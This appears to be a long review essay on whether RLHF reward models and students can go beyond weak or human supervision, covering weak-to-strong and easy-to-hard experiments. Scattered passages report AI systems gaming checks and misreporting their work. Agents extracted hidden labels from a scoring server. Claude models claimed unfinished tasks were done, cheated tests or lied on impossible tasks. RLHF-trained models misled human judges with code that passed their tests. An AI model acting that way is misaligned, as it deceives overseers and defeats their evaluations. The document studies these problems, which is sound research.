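Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. A reward model that judges only slightly better than its raters will miss most of the flaws they miss, even if the underlying model could detect many more.

The shortfall would also grow as the ceiling rises. PGR on the ChatGPT comparisons stayed low for all sizes of student. If raters' accuracy stays at 60% while the ceiling rises from 70% to 90%, a student with a PGR of 10% improves from 61% to 63%, and its shortfall grows from 9 points to 27.

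This is a forecast about models far more capable than their raters, and Burns and colleagues did not apply it to the ChatGPT of 2023. But the same result counts against the argument that ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training. If plain training on preferences closes only 10% to 30% of the gap, reward models don't improve much on their labels, and the third premise is true only to a small extent.

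### People's choices were the answer key

That objection is weaker than it looks, because the test used a small model in place of human raters and treated the human raters' own choices as the correct labels. If a rater missed a bug and chose the broken program, the test counted it as a mistake when the student preferred the working one.

Suppose raters pick the better reply in 80 of 100 comparisons, and in the other 20 they pick the worse reply because it is longer. A small model matches their choices in 65 comparisons. A large model trained on their choices also learns to favor long replies, and matches them in 90. A student that always picked the better reply would match them in only 80, so its PGR would be (80 − 65) / (90 − 65), or 0.6. A student that matched them in 90 would have a PGR of 1, although at least 10 of its choices would be wrong.

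The test measures how much of people's judgment a large model can recover from a small model's imitation of it. So it can't show a reward model surpassing people, and its low PGR isn't evidence that reward models fail to surpass them. To apply the result to RLHF, we have to assume that raters fall short of the truth in much the same way as a small model falls short of raters.

The choice of answer key might also explain some of the gap between these results and those on the language tasks. Raters have shared habits, and OpenAI gave them rules to follow. A ceiling model can learn these habits and rules directly from raters' choices, but a student can learn them only if the small model did, because pretraining gives it no particular reason to expect them. Wen and colleagues' invented rater, who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, is an extreme case. Raters' random errors in the test data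 can't explain the gap, because they don't change PGR. If 20% of the test labels were flipped at random, scores of 70%, 75% and 80% would become 62%, 65% and 68%, and PGR would still be 0.5. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the two sets of results as an open question, and raters' shared habits and rules are only one possible answer.

A direct test would be to train a reward model on raters' choices and score it against something more reliable than raters. For example, researchers could insert bugs into some programs and have raters compare them with working ones. The reward model would pass if it preferred the working program more often than the raters did. Burns and colleagues suggest a related check, in which third-grade children supervise a strong model. The labels would contain real human mistakes, and adults could supply the right answers.

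### Leaving out reinforcement learning

Burns and colleagues also left out the last stage of RLHF, in which the reward model is used to train a language model. They only measured reward models' accuracy on existing pairs of replies. That accuracy doesn't show how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning, which also finds replies that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Burns and colleagues list this among the questions for later work.

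In one version of their experiment in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained a weak language model with RLHF on people's choices and had it label new comparisons. They fitted a second reward model to those labels and used it to train a stronger language model. They studied cases where the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak model was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although their measure doesn't require intent to deceive. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the strong model's scores was most strongly associated with these errors.

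This result shows where a weak supervisor is likely to help little, but it resolves neither problem with the earlier test. Osooli and colleagues judged each language model by which of two existing replies it assigned a higher probability, so they didn't measure whether its own replies had improved. They also treated people's choices as the correct answers.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to testing a finished assistant. The researchers took an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had trained only on sample answers and trained it directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The original Tülu 3 recipe used strong models to help produce the preferred answers, while the new one had a 3-billion-parameter model write them and paired each with a worse answer. The resulting assistant scored 0.4 points higher on average than the original, effectively a tie.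 In another version, a small Llama model wrote the preferred answers, and the assistant gained 5.5 points on grade-school math problems, although the small model was worse at them than the assistant had been before this training.

Here the assistant learned from answers worse than those it could already write, and a math test has an answer key that doesn't depend on raters' preferences. But the weakness was in the answers, and the judgments about which was better may have been sound. A model can learn the direction of improvement from two mediocre answers if the preferred one really is better. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people can usefully compare work below the model's level, but it doesn't show that a model will correct comparisons that rank the worse answer higher.

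### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research ways to raise PGR on preference data. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, public datasets about the helpfulness of chat replies. The test included held-out comparisons from both datasets and comparisons from the reward model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

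Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, including plain training on the weak labels. Their best PGR was 0.23, close to the top of the range Burns and colleagues found with plain training on ChatGPT's comparisons.

They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vaguely worded direction to explore, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. An agent could submit its student's predictions to a server any number of times and get back a PGR. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

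Most of the agents' ideas were ways of deciding which labels to trust. One method trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them (PGR 0.68). Another kept the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's own internal measure of similarity between examples (PGR 0.75). The idea behind this second method is similar to the theory that students correct mistakes by treating neighboring examples alike.

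A third method, with a PGR of 0.78, corrected the labels before training on them. It had the strong model pick the better reply under several prompts and with the replies in both orders. It then estimated how often the weak supervisor was wrong on different kinds of examples and combined the weak labels with the strong model's choices. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method of weighting raters by reliability, with the strong model as an extra rater.

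Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and on examples like this one it is right 70% of the time. The strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better. Bayes' rule gives

P(A is better) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

The corrected label therefore favors B. If the strong model had assigned A a 45% chance, the result would have been 0.66, and the label would still have favored A. The method can correct a label only when the strong model's own probability is well away from 50%.

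### The production test

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of chat replies for helpfulness. Their best version improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, the method tested had scored 0.78 and another had scored 0.97.

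The researchers attribute this result to the strong model's opinions on the production comparisons, which were too faint to correct many labels, as in the 45% example. They suspect they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew, because they asked it to choose between A and B with a single token. It might have given clearer opinions if they had let it reason first. Another result from the same study makes this more plausible. A different method the agents developed also relied on the strong model's initial opinions. It worked on math, with a PGR of 0.75, but made results worse on code, where those opinions were much less accurate.

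A less favorable explanation is that the agents had fitted their methods to the test. Unlimited submissions let them try many random seeds and keep the luckiest. Some agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic reports that it found and disqualified entries that cheated, but choosing the best of many honest attempts also inflates a score.

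Overfitting can't fully explain the agents' success, because their best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code after the researchers adjusted only its settings. These two tests are also more informative because the task was to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones rather than to predict a preference. But the researchers didn't report trying that method on Sonnet 4, so these results don't show how well it would have worked there.

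The method may also have had little to correct, since production comparisons might contain fewer mistakes than labels from a half-billion-parameter model. If the held-out labels were raters' choices, the method would have lost points for correcting mistakes that raters shared. The published account gives neither a supervisor's score nor a ceiling for the production test, so nobody outside Anthropic can convert the 0.5 points into a PGR. The method closed half the gap between the two if that gap was 1 point, but only a twentieth if it was 10 points.

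The researchers' own explanation has the most direct support, but one trial of one method can't rule out the others. The trial is also limited evidence about ordinary RLHF. It shows that a special method added little to Anthropic's usual training on these comparisons, but not how much the reward model had already surpassed its labels through the usual training.

### Moving to another dataset

A reward model also has to judge conversations unlike those in its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a weak supervisor on half of one dataset, trained a student on the other half after the supervisor had relabeled it, and tested both models on that dataset and on the other two of the same kind. They used a pair of Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters)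 and a pair of Qwen models (1.7 billion and 8 billion).

Some students that did well on their own dataset did badly elsewhere. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with that dataset's labels 75.7% of the time, but with the labels on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons only 54.4% of the time, not much better than guessing. The same large model reached 72.6% on Anthropic's comparisons when it was trained on Anthropic's labels.

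Le and colleagues conclude that gains on the training dataset can hide a failure to learn preferences that apply more widely. Their full results support a milder conclusion. With plain training, students beat their supervisors on the training dataset in 9 of 12 cases. On unfamiliar datasets, they did so in 22 of 24, although some of these gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The HelpSteer3 student did poorly on Anthropic's comparisons, but its supervisor did slightly worse, at 53.0%. Students therefore usually kept their advantage over their supervisors on unfamiliar datasets, but the accuracy of both often fell.

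Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of the accuracy lost on unfamiliar datasets. Students with plain training scored an average of 6.4 points below a large model trained on the new dataset's own labels. A large model trained on the original dataset's correct labels still fell about 5.2 points short.

The datasets differ in many ways. The average preferred reply in HelpSteer3 is about seven times as long as in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The labels also come from different sources. Anthropic's comparisons record crowdworkers' choices, HelpSteer3 combines ratings from several annotators, and UltraFeedback, the third helpfulness dataset, uses evaluations by GPT-4. When a reward model trained on one dataset disagrees with the labels in another, it may be wrong, or the two sets of judges may use different standards.

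Le and colleagues also tried to improve transfer by penalizing the student when its internal representations moved too far from the pretrained model's. This cut the average loss due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 and added about 14% to the training time in a typical run. The result is consistent with the idea that students do better than their supervisors by using what they learned in pretraining, and that plain training on weak labels can overwrite some of it. But the method didn't help with every pair of datasets, and they don't claim that changes in the representations are the only cause of poor transfer.

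They didn't run reinforcement learning either, but they used some of the reward models to pick the best of four replies in UltraFeedback. A Llama student with plain training picked the top reply 54% of the time when trained on UltraFeedback and 45% of the time when trained on HelpSteer3. Guessing would give 25%, so a reward model trained on another dataset was still useful, though less so.

### A PGR of 1,537.5%

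One of Le and colleagues' students had a PGR of 1,537.5%. It was a Qwen model that trained with the confidence term on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmlessness. Its supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The student gained only 1.23 points, but the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was 0.08 points, far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. If the ceiling model had scored 0.16 points lower, at 87.89%, PGR would have been about −1,540% with the same student and supervisor. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the student instead scored 0.39 points below its supervisor.

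A PGR above 100% means that the student agreed with the test labels more often than an identical model trained on the correct labels. This can be a meaningful result, since the supervisor's probabilities may have averaged out raters' random slips. With plain training, the PGR of the Llama students on their own datasets ranged from 32% to 146%. But the ceiling was only about 2 to 5 points above the supervisor in those cases, so these percentages are also sensitive to small changes in the scores.

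Le and colleagues therefore also report the student's gain in percentage points, on its own dataset and on the others. A gain in points doesn't show how much of the model's ability remains unused, but a tiny gap can't inflate it. The 10% that Burns and colleagues found is less vulnerable to this problem because it describes the usual result over many pairs of models, some very different in size. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose their two Qwen models partly because the gap between them was substantial, so a tiny gap doesn't explain the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

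## Training on easy tasks and performing on hard ones

Developers can avoid some of their raters' mistakes by having them label only what they can judge. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons that required expertise they didn't have. But users still ask the finished model about those subjects, so what it learned from the comparisons raters made has to carry over to the ones they skipped. This easy-to-hard generalization is another way production training can depend on a model going beyond what its raters can judge, and it doesn't require the model to contradict any labels.

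In the earlier proofs example, raters were right on all 880 easy pairs but chose the smoother, flawed proof in 100 of the 120 subtle ones. If they label every pair, those 100 labels train the reward model to prefer smooth proofs. If they skip the subtle pairs, every label is correct, but the training data include no proofs with subtle flaws.

The reward model could still learn to prefer smooth proofs rather than sound ones. Suppose the sound proof is also the smoother one in 800 of the 880 easy pairs. A reward model that always preferred the smoother proof would match 91% of its labels but fail on most of the subtle pairs.

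### Easy examples and college questions

Hase and colleagues measured how much a model loses by training only on easy questions. They used four public question sets: science for 3rd to 8th grade, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and grade-school math problems. Six of their seven measures of difficulty were meant to capture what people find hard: grade level, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh measured how well other models predicted the answer after some training. Which questions counted as hardest often depended on the measure.

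In the main experiment, they put eight or ten solved questions in a prompt for Llama 2 70B, an open base model, and then tested it on hard questions. The supervision gap recovered (SGR) compares three scores on those hard questions:

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Here "easy" is the score after training on easy examples, "hard" is the score after training on hard ones, and "untrained" is the score with no examples. Examples in a prompt count as training. If the model gets 50% right with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80%.

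SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On the high-school and college questions, it was close to 100% for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Training the model's parameters on 160 questions instead of using a prompt gave similar results, except on the math problems, where easy training data worked less well.

Hase and colleagues think the easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had. The examples did more than show the model the answer format. Their difficulty also mattered, because the scores changed when the researchers used trivially simple questions in the same format.

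The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. With 8th-grade science questions as examples, SGR on college questions was 74%, and with 3rd-grade questions it fell to 57%. The 3rd-grade questions still gave more than half the benefit of college-level ones, but we can't assume the benefit would survive a much larger gap.

The most useful result for RLHF is that when 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. Hase and colleagues assumed the higher error rate because hard questions are harder to label. Training on easy data also gave better results more often than not when hard labels cost twice as much and the budget was fixed. This supports telling raters to skip what they can't judge. The case may be even stronger with real raters, because they can share mistakes that a model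 learns to copy, which a simple error rate doesn't capture.

### Why SGR and PGR aren't comparable

An SGR of 70% to 100% is not directly comparable to the performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 10% that Burns and colleagues found on ChatGPT's comparisons, because the two ratios use different baselines. PGR starts from the performance of the weak supervisor, while SGR starts from that of the untrained strong model.

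Suppose a weak supervisor scores 50%, the untrained strong model 70%, and the strong model with the best available training 80%. A student that scores 76% has a PGR of (76 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 87%, but an SGR of (76 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 60%. Hase and colleagues chose the untrained strong model as their baseline because, in their experiments, large untrained models did much better than small trained ones.

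The training labels also differed, and Hase and colleagues tested models on questions with an answer key, whereas the 10% figure is for people's preferences. These numbers don't show whether a company would do better with a few reliable labels or many unreliable ones. To find out, someone would have to train the same model both ways and test both versions on the same hard questions.

In a rough attempt at this, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the questions in their language tasks by difficulty, then trained students on correct labels for the easiest 30% or 50%. Accuracy on the hard questions rose more steeply with the student's size than it had with weak labels. But they called the results preliminary, and GPT-4's rankings may have been noisy enough that some hard questions ended up in the easy set.

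### A reward model for harder mathematics

Sun and colleagues came closer to RLHF, because they trained reward models on easy problems and used them to judge hard ones. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The training data included solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Their main reward models scored each step of a solution and were trained on labels from people in one dataset and from an automatic procedure in another.

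They first used the reward models to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Suppose a model writes five solutions. Three give the answer 12, and the reward model scores each at 0.2. The other two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by the scores picks 15, by 1.6 to 0.6.

Weighted voting beat majority voting, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of the test problems right. Majority voting over 256 solutions gave about 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. The ability to judge solutions carried over well, which makes sense because judging solutions can be easier than producing them.

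Sun and colleagues then used the reward models in reinforcement learning, with less impressive results. Their best 7-billion-parameter model, which had human or automatic supervision only on levels 1 to 3, scored 34.0% across all levels. An earlier model trained with reinforcement learning on all five levels scored 33.0%, and one trained only to imitate solutions from all five levels scored 31.4%.

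But most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, accuracy rose from 14.9% before reinforcement learning to 16.0% after. The published percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the model solved 42 of them instead of 39. The number of easy problems it solved rose from 105 to 128.

Practice on hard questions may not have helped. One training algorithm reached 34.0% with practice on questions from every level, using the reward model to score its answers to the hard ones. Another reached the same scores with practice on easy questions alone. When it also practiced on the hard questions, its accuracy on hard problems fell to 10.7%. In the dataset where people had labeled the steps, the number of hard problems solved rose from 32 to 39, but practice on easy problems with known answers had already raised it to 37.

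The test also used some supervision on hard problems. Sun and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on 500 other problems from all five difficulty levels. A developer whose raters couldn't judge hard problems would be unable to do this.

The reward models did better on programming, where Sun and colleagues used them only to choose between answers. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a reward model trained on introductory problems picked one. On interview-level problems, the chosen program was fully correct 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a model trained on all levels that wrote only one program per problem. On competition problems, the two approaches solved 3 out of 100 and 2 out of 100, too few to show which was better.

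Together, these experiments are good evidence that a reward model can be useful on problems harder than the ones people labeled, but weak evidence that it can train another model to solve those harder problems.

### Where easy training didn't help

Chess puzzles gave a worse result. Each puzzle on the website Lichess has an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve the puzzle and falls when they succeed. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested the models on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

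Training on easy puzzles improved the models' average score over the whole test set, and often improved their scores on puzzles rated 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse, so their SGR on those puzzles would have been about zero or negative.

The chess results may differ from Hase and colleagues' because the questions are hard for different reasons. A college science question can be hard for people because few of them know the subject, but a model may have already learned it. A hard chess puzzle may require calculating further ahead, and training on puzzles that need little calculation can't draw out that ability if the model doesn't have it. It may even teach the model to settle for the obvious move.

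On language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. With correct labels and a fixed number of training examples, including harder questions generally raised accuracy. Large models still often did well when trained only on easy questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also found limited transfer in a more systematic study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from how thousands of language models answered them, using a formula from educational testing. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores.

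One study sorted each of its datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models did worse than they had without this training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on the next few groups but quickly got worse from the middle of the scale upward.

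Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated easy-to-hard generalization. That may be true of questions that are hard for models, but their measure of difficulty had little relation to what people find hard. Across datasets, most of its correlations with human measures were weak, and some were negative. In the MATH problems, for example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models.

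RLHF depends on what people can judge, so Hase and colleagues' measures are more relevant to it. The weak correlations could also help explain their good results. If the questions that are easy for people include many that are hard for models, labels on those easy questions already cover much of what is difficult for a model.

The training setup may also have reduced transfer. Kordi and colleagues started with models that companies had already trained to follow instructions, so there was less untapped ability to draw out than in a base model. They also trained all of a model's parameters, in some cases on fewer than 120 questions, which could easily damage abilities it already had. Their study is a good reason to doubt that easy data is always enough, but it doesn't show that raters' easy comparisons fail to transfer to hard tasks.

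### Following instructions on tasks nobody rated

A general assistant has to do far more kinds of task than raters can cover. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both made up a tiny part of its training data. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 listed four possible answers without choosing one. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

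The InstructGPT paper chose these prompts to illustrate the effect and didn't measure how often it occurred. InstructGPT often replied in English to people who had written in another language. GPT-3 could do the same tasks too, with more careful prompting. A willingness to do what the user asks therefore seems to have carried over from the training, while the knowledge of French and code came from pretraining.

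The behavior didn't carry over to every kind of prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it offered several theories. The researchers thought it accepted the false assumption because few of its training prompts contained one.

In a forum discussion of the weak-to-strong experiments, one commenter argued that developers would deliberately rely on transfer from easy tasks to hard ones. If a company asked raters to choose between two plans they couldn't understand, the raters would choose more or less at random, and the company would realize that the data was useless. It would do better to train the model to follow instructions on a wide variety of tasks that people can judge, then tell it to do the incomprehensible task well without hurting anyone. The commenter thought that the model would learn to follow instructions in general,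 not only on tasks within human ability, unless it was deliberately deceiving its developers.

This is a plausible description of much ordinary post-training. If it is right, production training relies more on easy-to-hard generalization than on models correcting their labels. But it assumes that raters notice when a task is beyond them, because telling them to skip difficult comparisons removes only the ones they recognize as difficult. Someone comparing two plans in a language they don't know will notice, but the raters in the proofs example wouldn't, and ChatGPT's raters didn't when they called faulty answers flawless.

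"Do this well" is also ambiguous, because it could mean doing good work or doing work that looks good to a rater. On easy tasks, work that looks good usually is good, so a model can't learn from the labels which one people want. The difference appears only when the work is hard to check.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts of large, hard-to-check tasks and then said it had finished. For example, it left out substantial parts of a small research project and didn't mention this in its report. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem. Both models behaved well more often on ordinary programming tasks, which are easier to check.

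This evidence is mostly Greenblatt's experience of giving unusually difficult work to models that newer versions have since replaced. It also may not show a failure of easy-to-hard generalization. Greenblatt suspects the main cause was that developers graded hard-to-check tasks during training in a way that rewarded models for appearing to succeed. If so, developers trained on tasks that their graders couldn't reliably judge, which the forum commenter had expected them to avoid.

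Impossible tasks allow a cleaner test, because any claim of success must be false, so nobody has to judge the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) collects two such results from developers' own reports. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed its task in 29% of samples. Apollo Research also tested the earlier GPT-5.4 and found a lower rate, 7%. A model's honesty on tasks it can do evidently doesn't guarantee its honesty on tasks it can't.

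### Tests of what carries over

Easy examples may fail to separate the truth from something that usually goes with it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding distractions to hard examples. For one of their methods, they trained a linear probe of the model's activations on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to choose between correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems.

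In one version, the researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and indicated in the prompt that a character agreed with it. This lowered the accuracy of most of their methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. The researchers suggest that agreement is more prominent than punctuation in the model's internal representations, so a method meant to find truth is more likely to find agreement instead.

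Canavan and colleagues also tested short political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method, including the probe trained on numbers, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. They conclude that earlier test sets were too favorable because those sets contained no feature more prominent than truth.

This is a severe test, because statements about numbers have little in common with political claims, and raters' comparisons would be much more varied. The researchers also used only prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models, so they didn't test a reward model or train a whole network. But the same failure could occur in the proofs example, where smoothness and soundness mostly go together on the easy pairs.

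Reinforcement learning seems to carry over from easy tasks to hard ones better than imitation does when a computer can check the answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning and graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning on sample answers helped with the larger problems, and reinforcement learning helped most. When the representation of a problem changed instead, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although a two-stage training program improved it. A model trained on easy problems may therefore solve larger versions of them but not equally easy problems in an unfamiliar form.

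The benefit may also depend on the model already having some ability. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) tested models on questions about probabilities in networks of causes and effects. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards carried over to more complex questions better than fine-tuning did, but only if the model could answer some questions correctly before training. This fits the chess results, where training on easy puzzles couldn't provide the skill that hard ones required.

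These experiments used correct answers, so they don't test whether raters' judgments carry over. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing this, because its reward came from a learned judge. On hard problems, a randomly chosen correct answer still scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 89% of the time. But the judge was overconfident on these problems, giving answers a 28% chance of being right on average when only 17% were. On the full set of training problems, it had been slightly underconfident.

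The overconfidence matters less if a developer uses the judge only to rank answers. The researchers say that about a hundred labeled hard answers could correct it, but someone who can judge hard answers would have to provide the labels. The trained model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and didn't learn to solve new ones.

### Memorized answers and questions without an answer key

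Most of the test questions in this research have been public for years. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule out that their models had seen the hard questions, with answers, during pretraining. A model might then appear to generalize from easy questions when it was only remembering the answers to hard ones.

Memorization distorts SGR when the model gives memorized answers only after it has seen some examples. If it gives them without any training, all three scores rise equally and the ratio stays the same. Suppose that without memorization, the scores would be 50% with no training, 56% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, for an SGR of 60%. If either kind of example also brings out memorized answers worth 10 points, the last two scores become 66% and 70%, and SGR rises to 80%.

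This may not matter much to a company that only wants a useful assistant, because users also ask questions that have answers on the web. It matters more for work that nobody has done before. Hase and colleagues recommend testing models on private questions or on questions written after the pretraining data was collected.

Even new test questions need correct answers, so the published tests cover only things that somebody can judge. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions that people can't reliably answer however hard they try, such as unsolved problems in science. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that no rater could follow. A research plan or a long-term forecast has no similar check when someone has to decide whether to act on it.

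People disagree about how soon this will matter. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, argues that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly, and that they sometimes needed a model's help only because the records were long. That may be true of a careful reviewer with plenty of time, but it is less convincing for the contractors who supply training data, since OpenAI's code reviewers missed bugs even when they spent most of an hour on a short program.

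Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that good results on some tasks without clear answers don't show that training on easy tasks is enough. Models write well, for instance, but people can judge writing and have trained models on it directly. They also note that if people can't evaluate performance on a task, they can't directly measure whether training has carried over to it.

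They propose two substitutes. One is to test a model on research that people finished after its pretraining data was collected, so the outcome is known but the model hasn't seen it. The other is to use tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't.

The second would be especially useful for ordinary RLHF. A company could have its general raters compare answers in medicine or programming and skip any comparison they felt they couldn't judge. It would train one reward model on the remaining labels and another on specialists' labels for the same subjects. A separate group of specialists would then grade both models on the skipped comparisons. Another test set should contain comparisons that general raters had confidently gotten wrong, because raters wouldn't skip these and the wrong labels would stay in the training data.

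## When the model learns the raters' mistakes

When raters confidently get comparisons wrong, a model can learn the same mistakes from their labels. OpenAI saw something like this in 2017, when it used people's choices between short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp it. Anyone watching from that angle would tend to make the same mistake, so averaging more people's choices wouldn't have helped.

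### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of mistakes matters when the number of mistakes stays the same. In their simplest experiment, the supervisor and the student were both small classifiers that answered science questions from the internal activations of the same language model. The supervisor used only some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any answer the supervisor gave. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and its answers matched the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were right.

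The team then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was substantially more accurate than the labels. For a third set, the team randomly flipped some of a weak supervisor's labels. The student scored about as well as that supervisor had before the flipping, because it learned the systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

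Burns and colleagues also tried this on their language tasks. They kept the error rate fixed but put the wrong labels on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, on those the strong model was least sure of, or on those it was most confidently right about. The results varied widely. The student quickly picked up the pattern when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but it often kept improving throughout training when they were on random ones.

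In the most extreme test, the researchers made the weak model's answers trivial to copy. They added a sentence to every question, presenting the weak model's answer as the writer's opinion, and then asked what the student thought. Ordinary training recovered almost none of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.002), compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence term, PGR averaged only 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

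The student still had everything it had learned in pretraining, but the stated opinion matched every label, so agreeing with it was a perfect rule and very easy to learn. Raters don't write their choices into the prompt, but users often state their opinions there, and raters who tend to reward agreement create a weaker version of the same pattern.

### Which students copy more

On the language tasks, as on ChatGPT's comparisons, students of much smaller supervisors often improved at first and then got worse. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points, but finding that point requires correct labels. A developer without them could stop when the student best matched held-out weak labels, though this gained only about 5 of the 15 points.

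Students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller students did. This surprised the researchers, because the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and were trained to do so. One possible reason is that small models' errors are hard for large models to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to predict, because models pretrain on human text. A larger model probably has a better grasp of both the truth and what people are likely to believe. The experiments don't show which matters more when the supervisors are people.

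### When people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

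The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

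Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in judging them:

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
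| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the specific reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. But the model's broken programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

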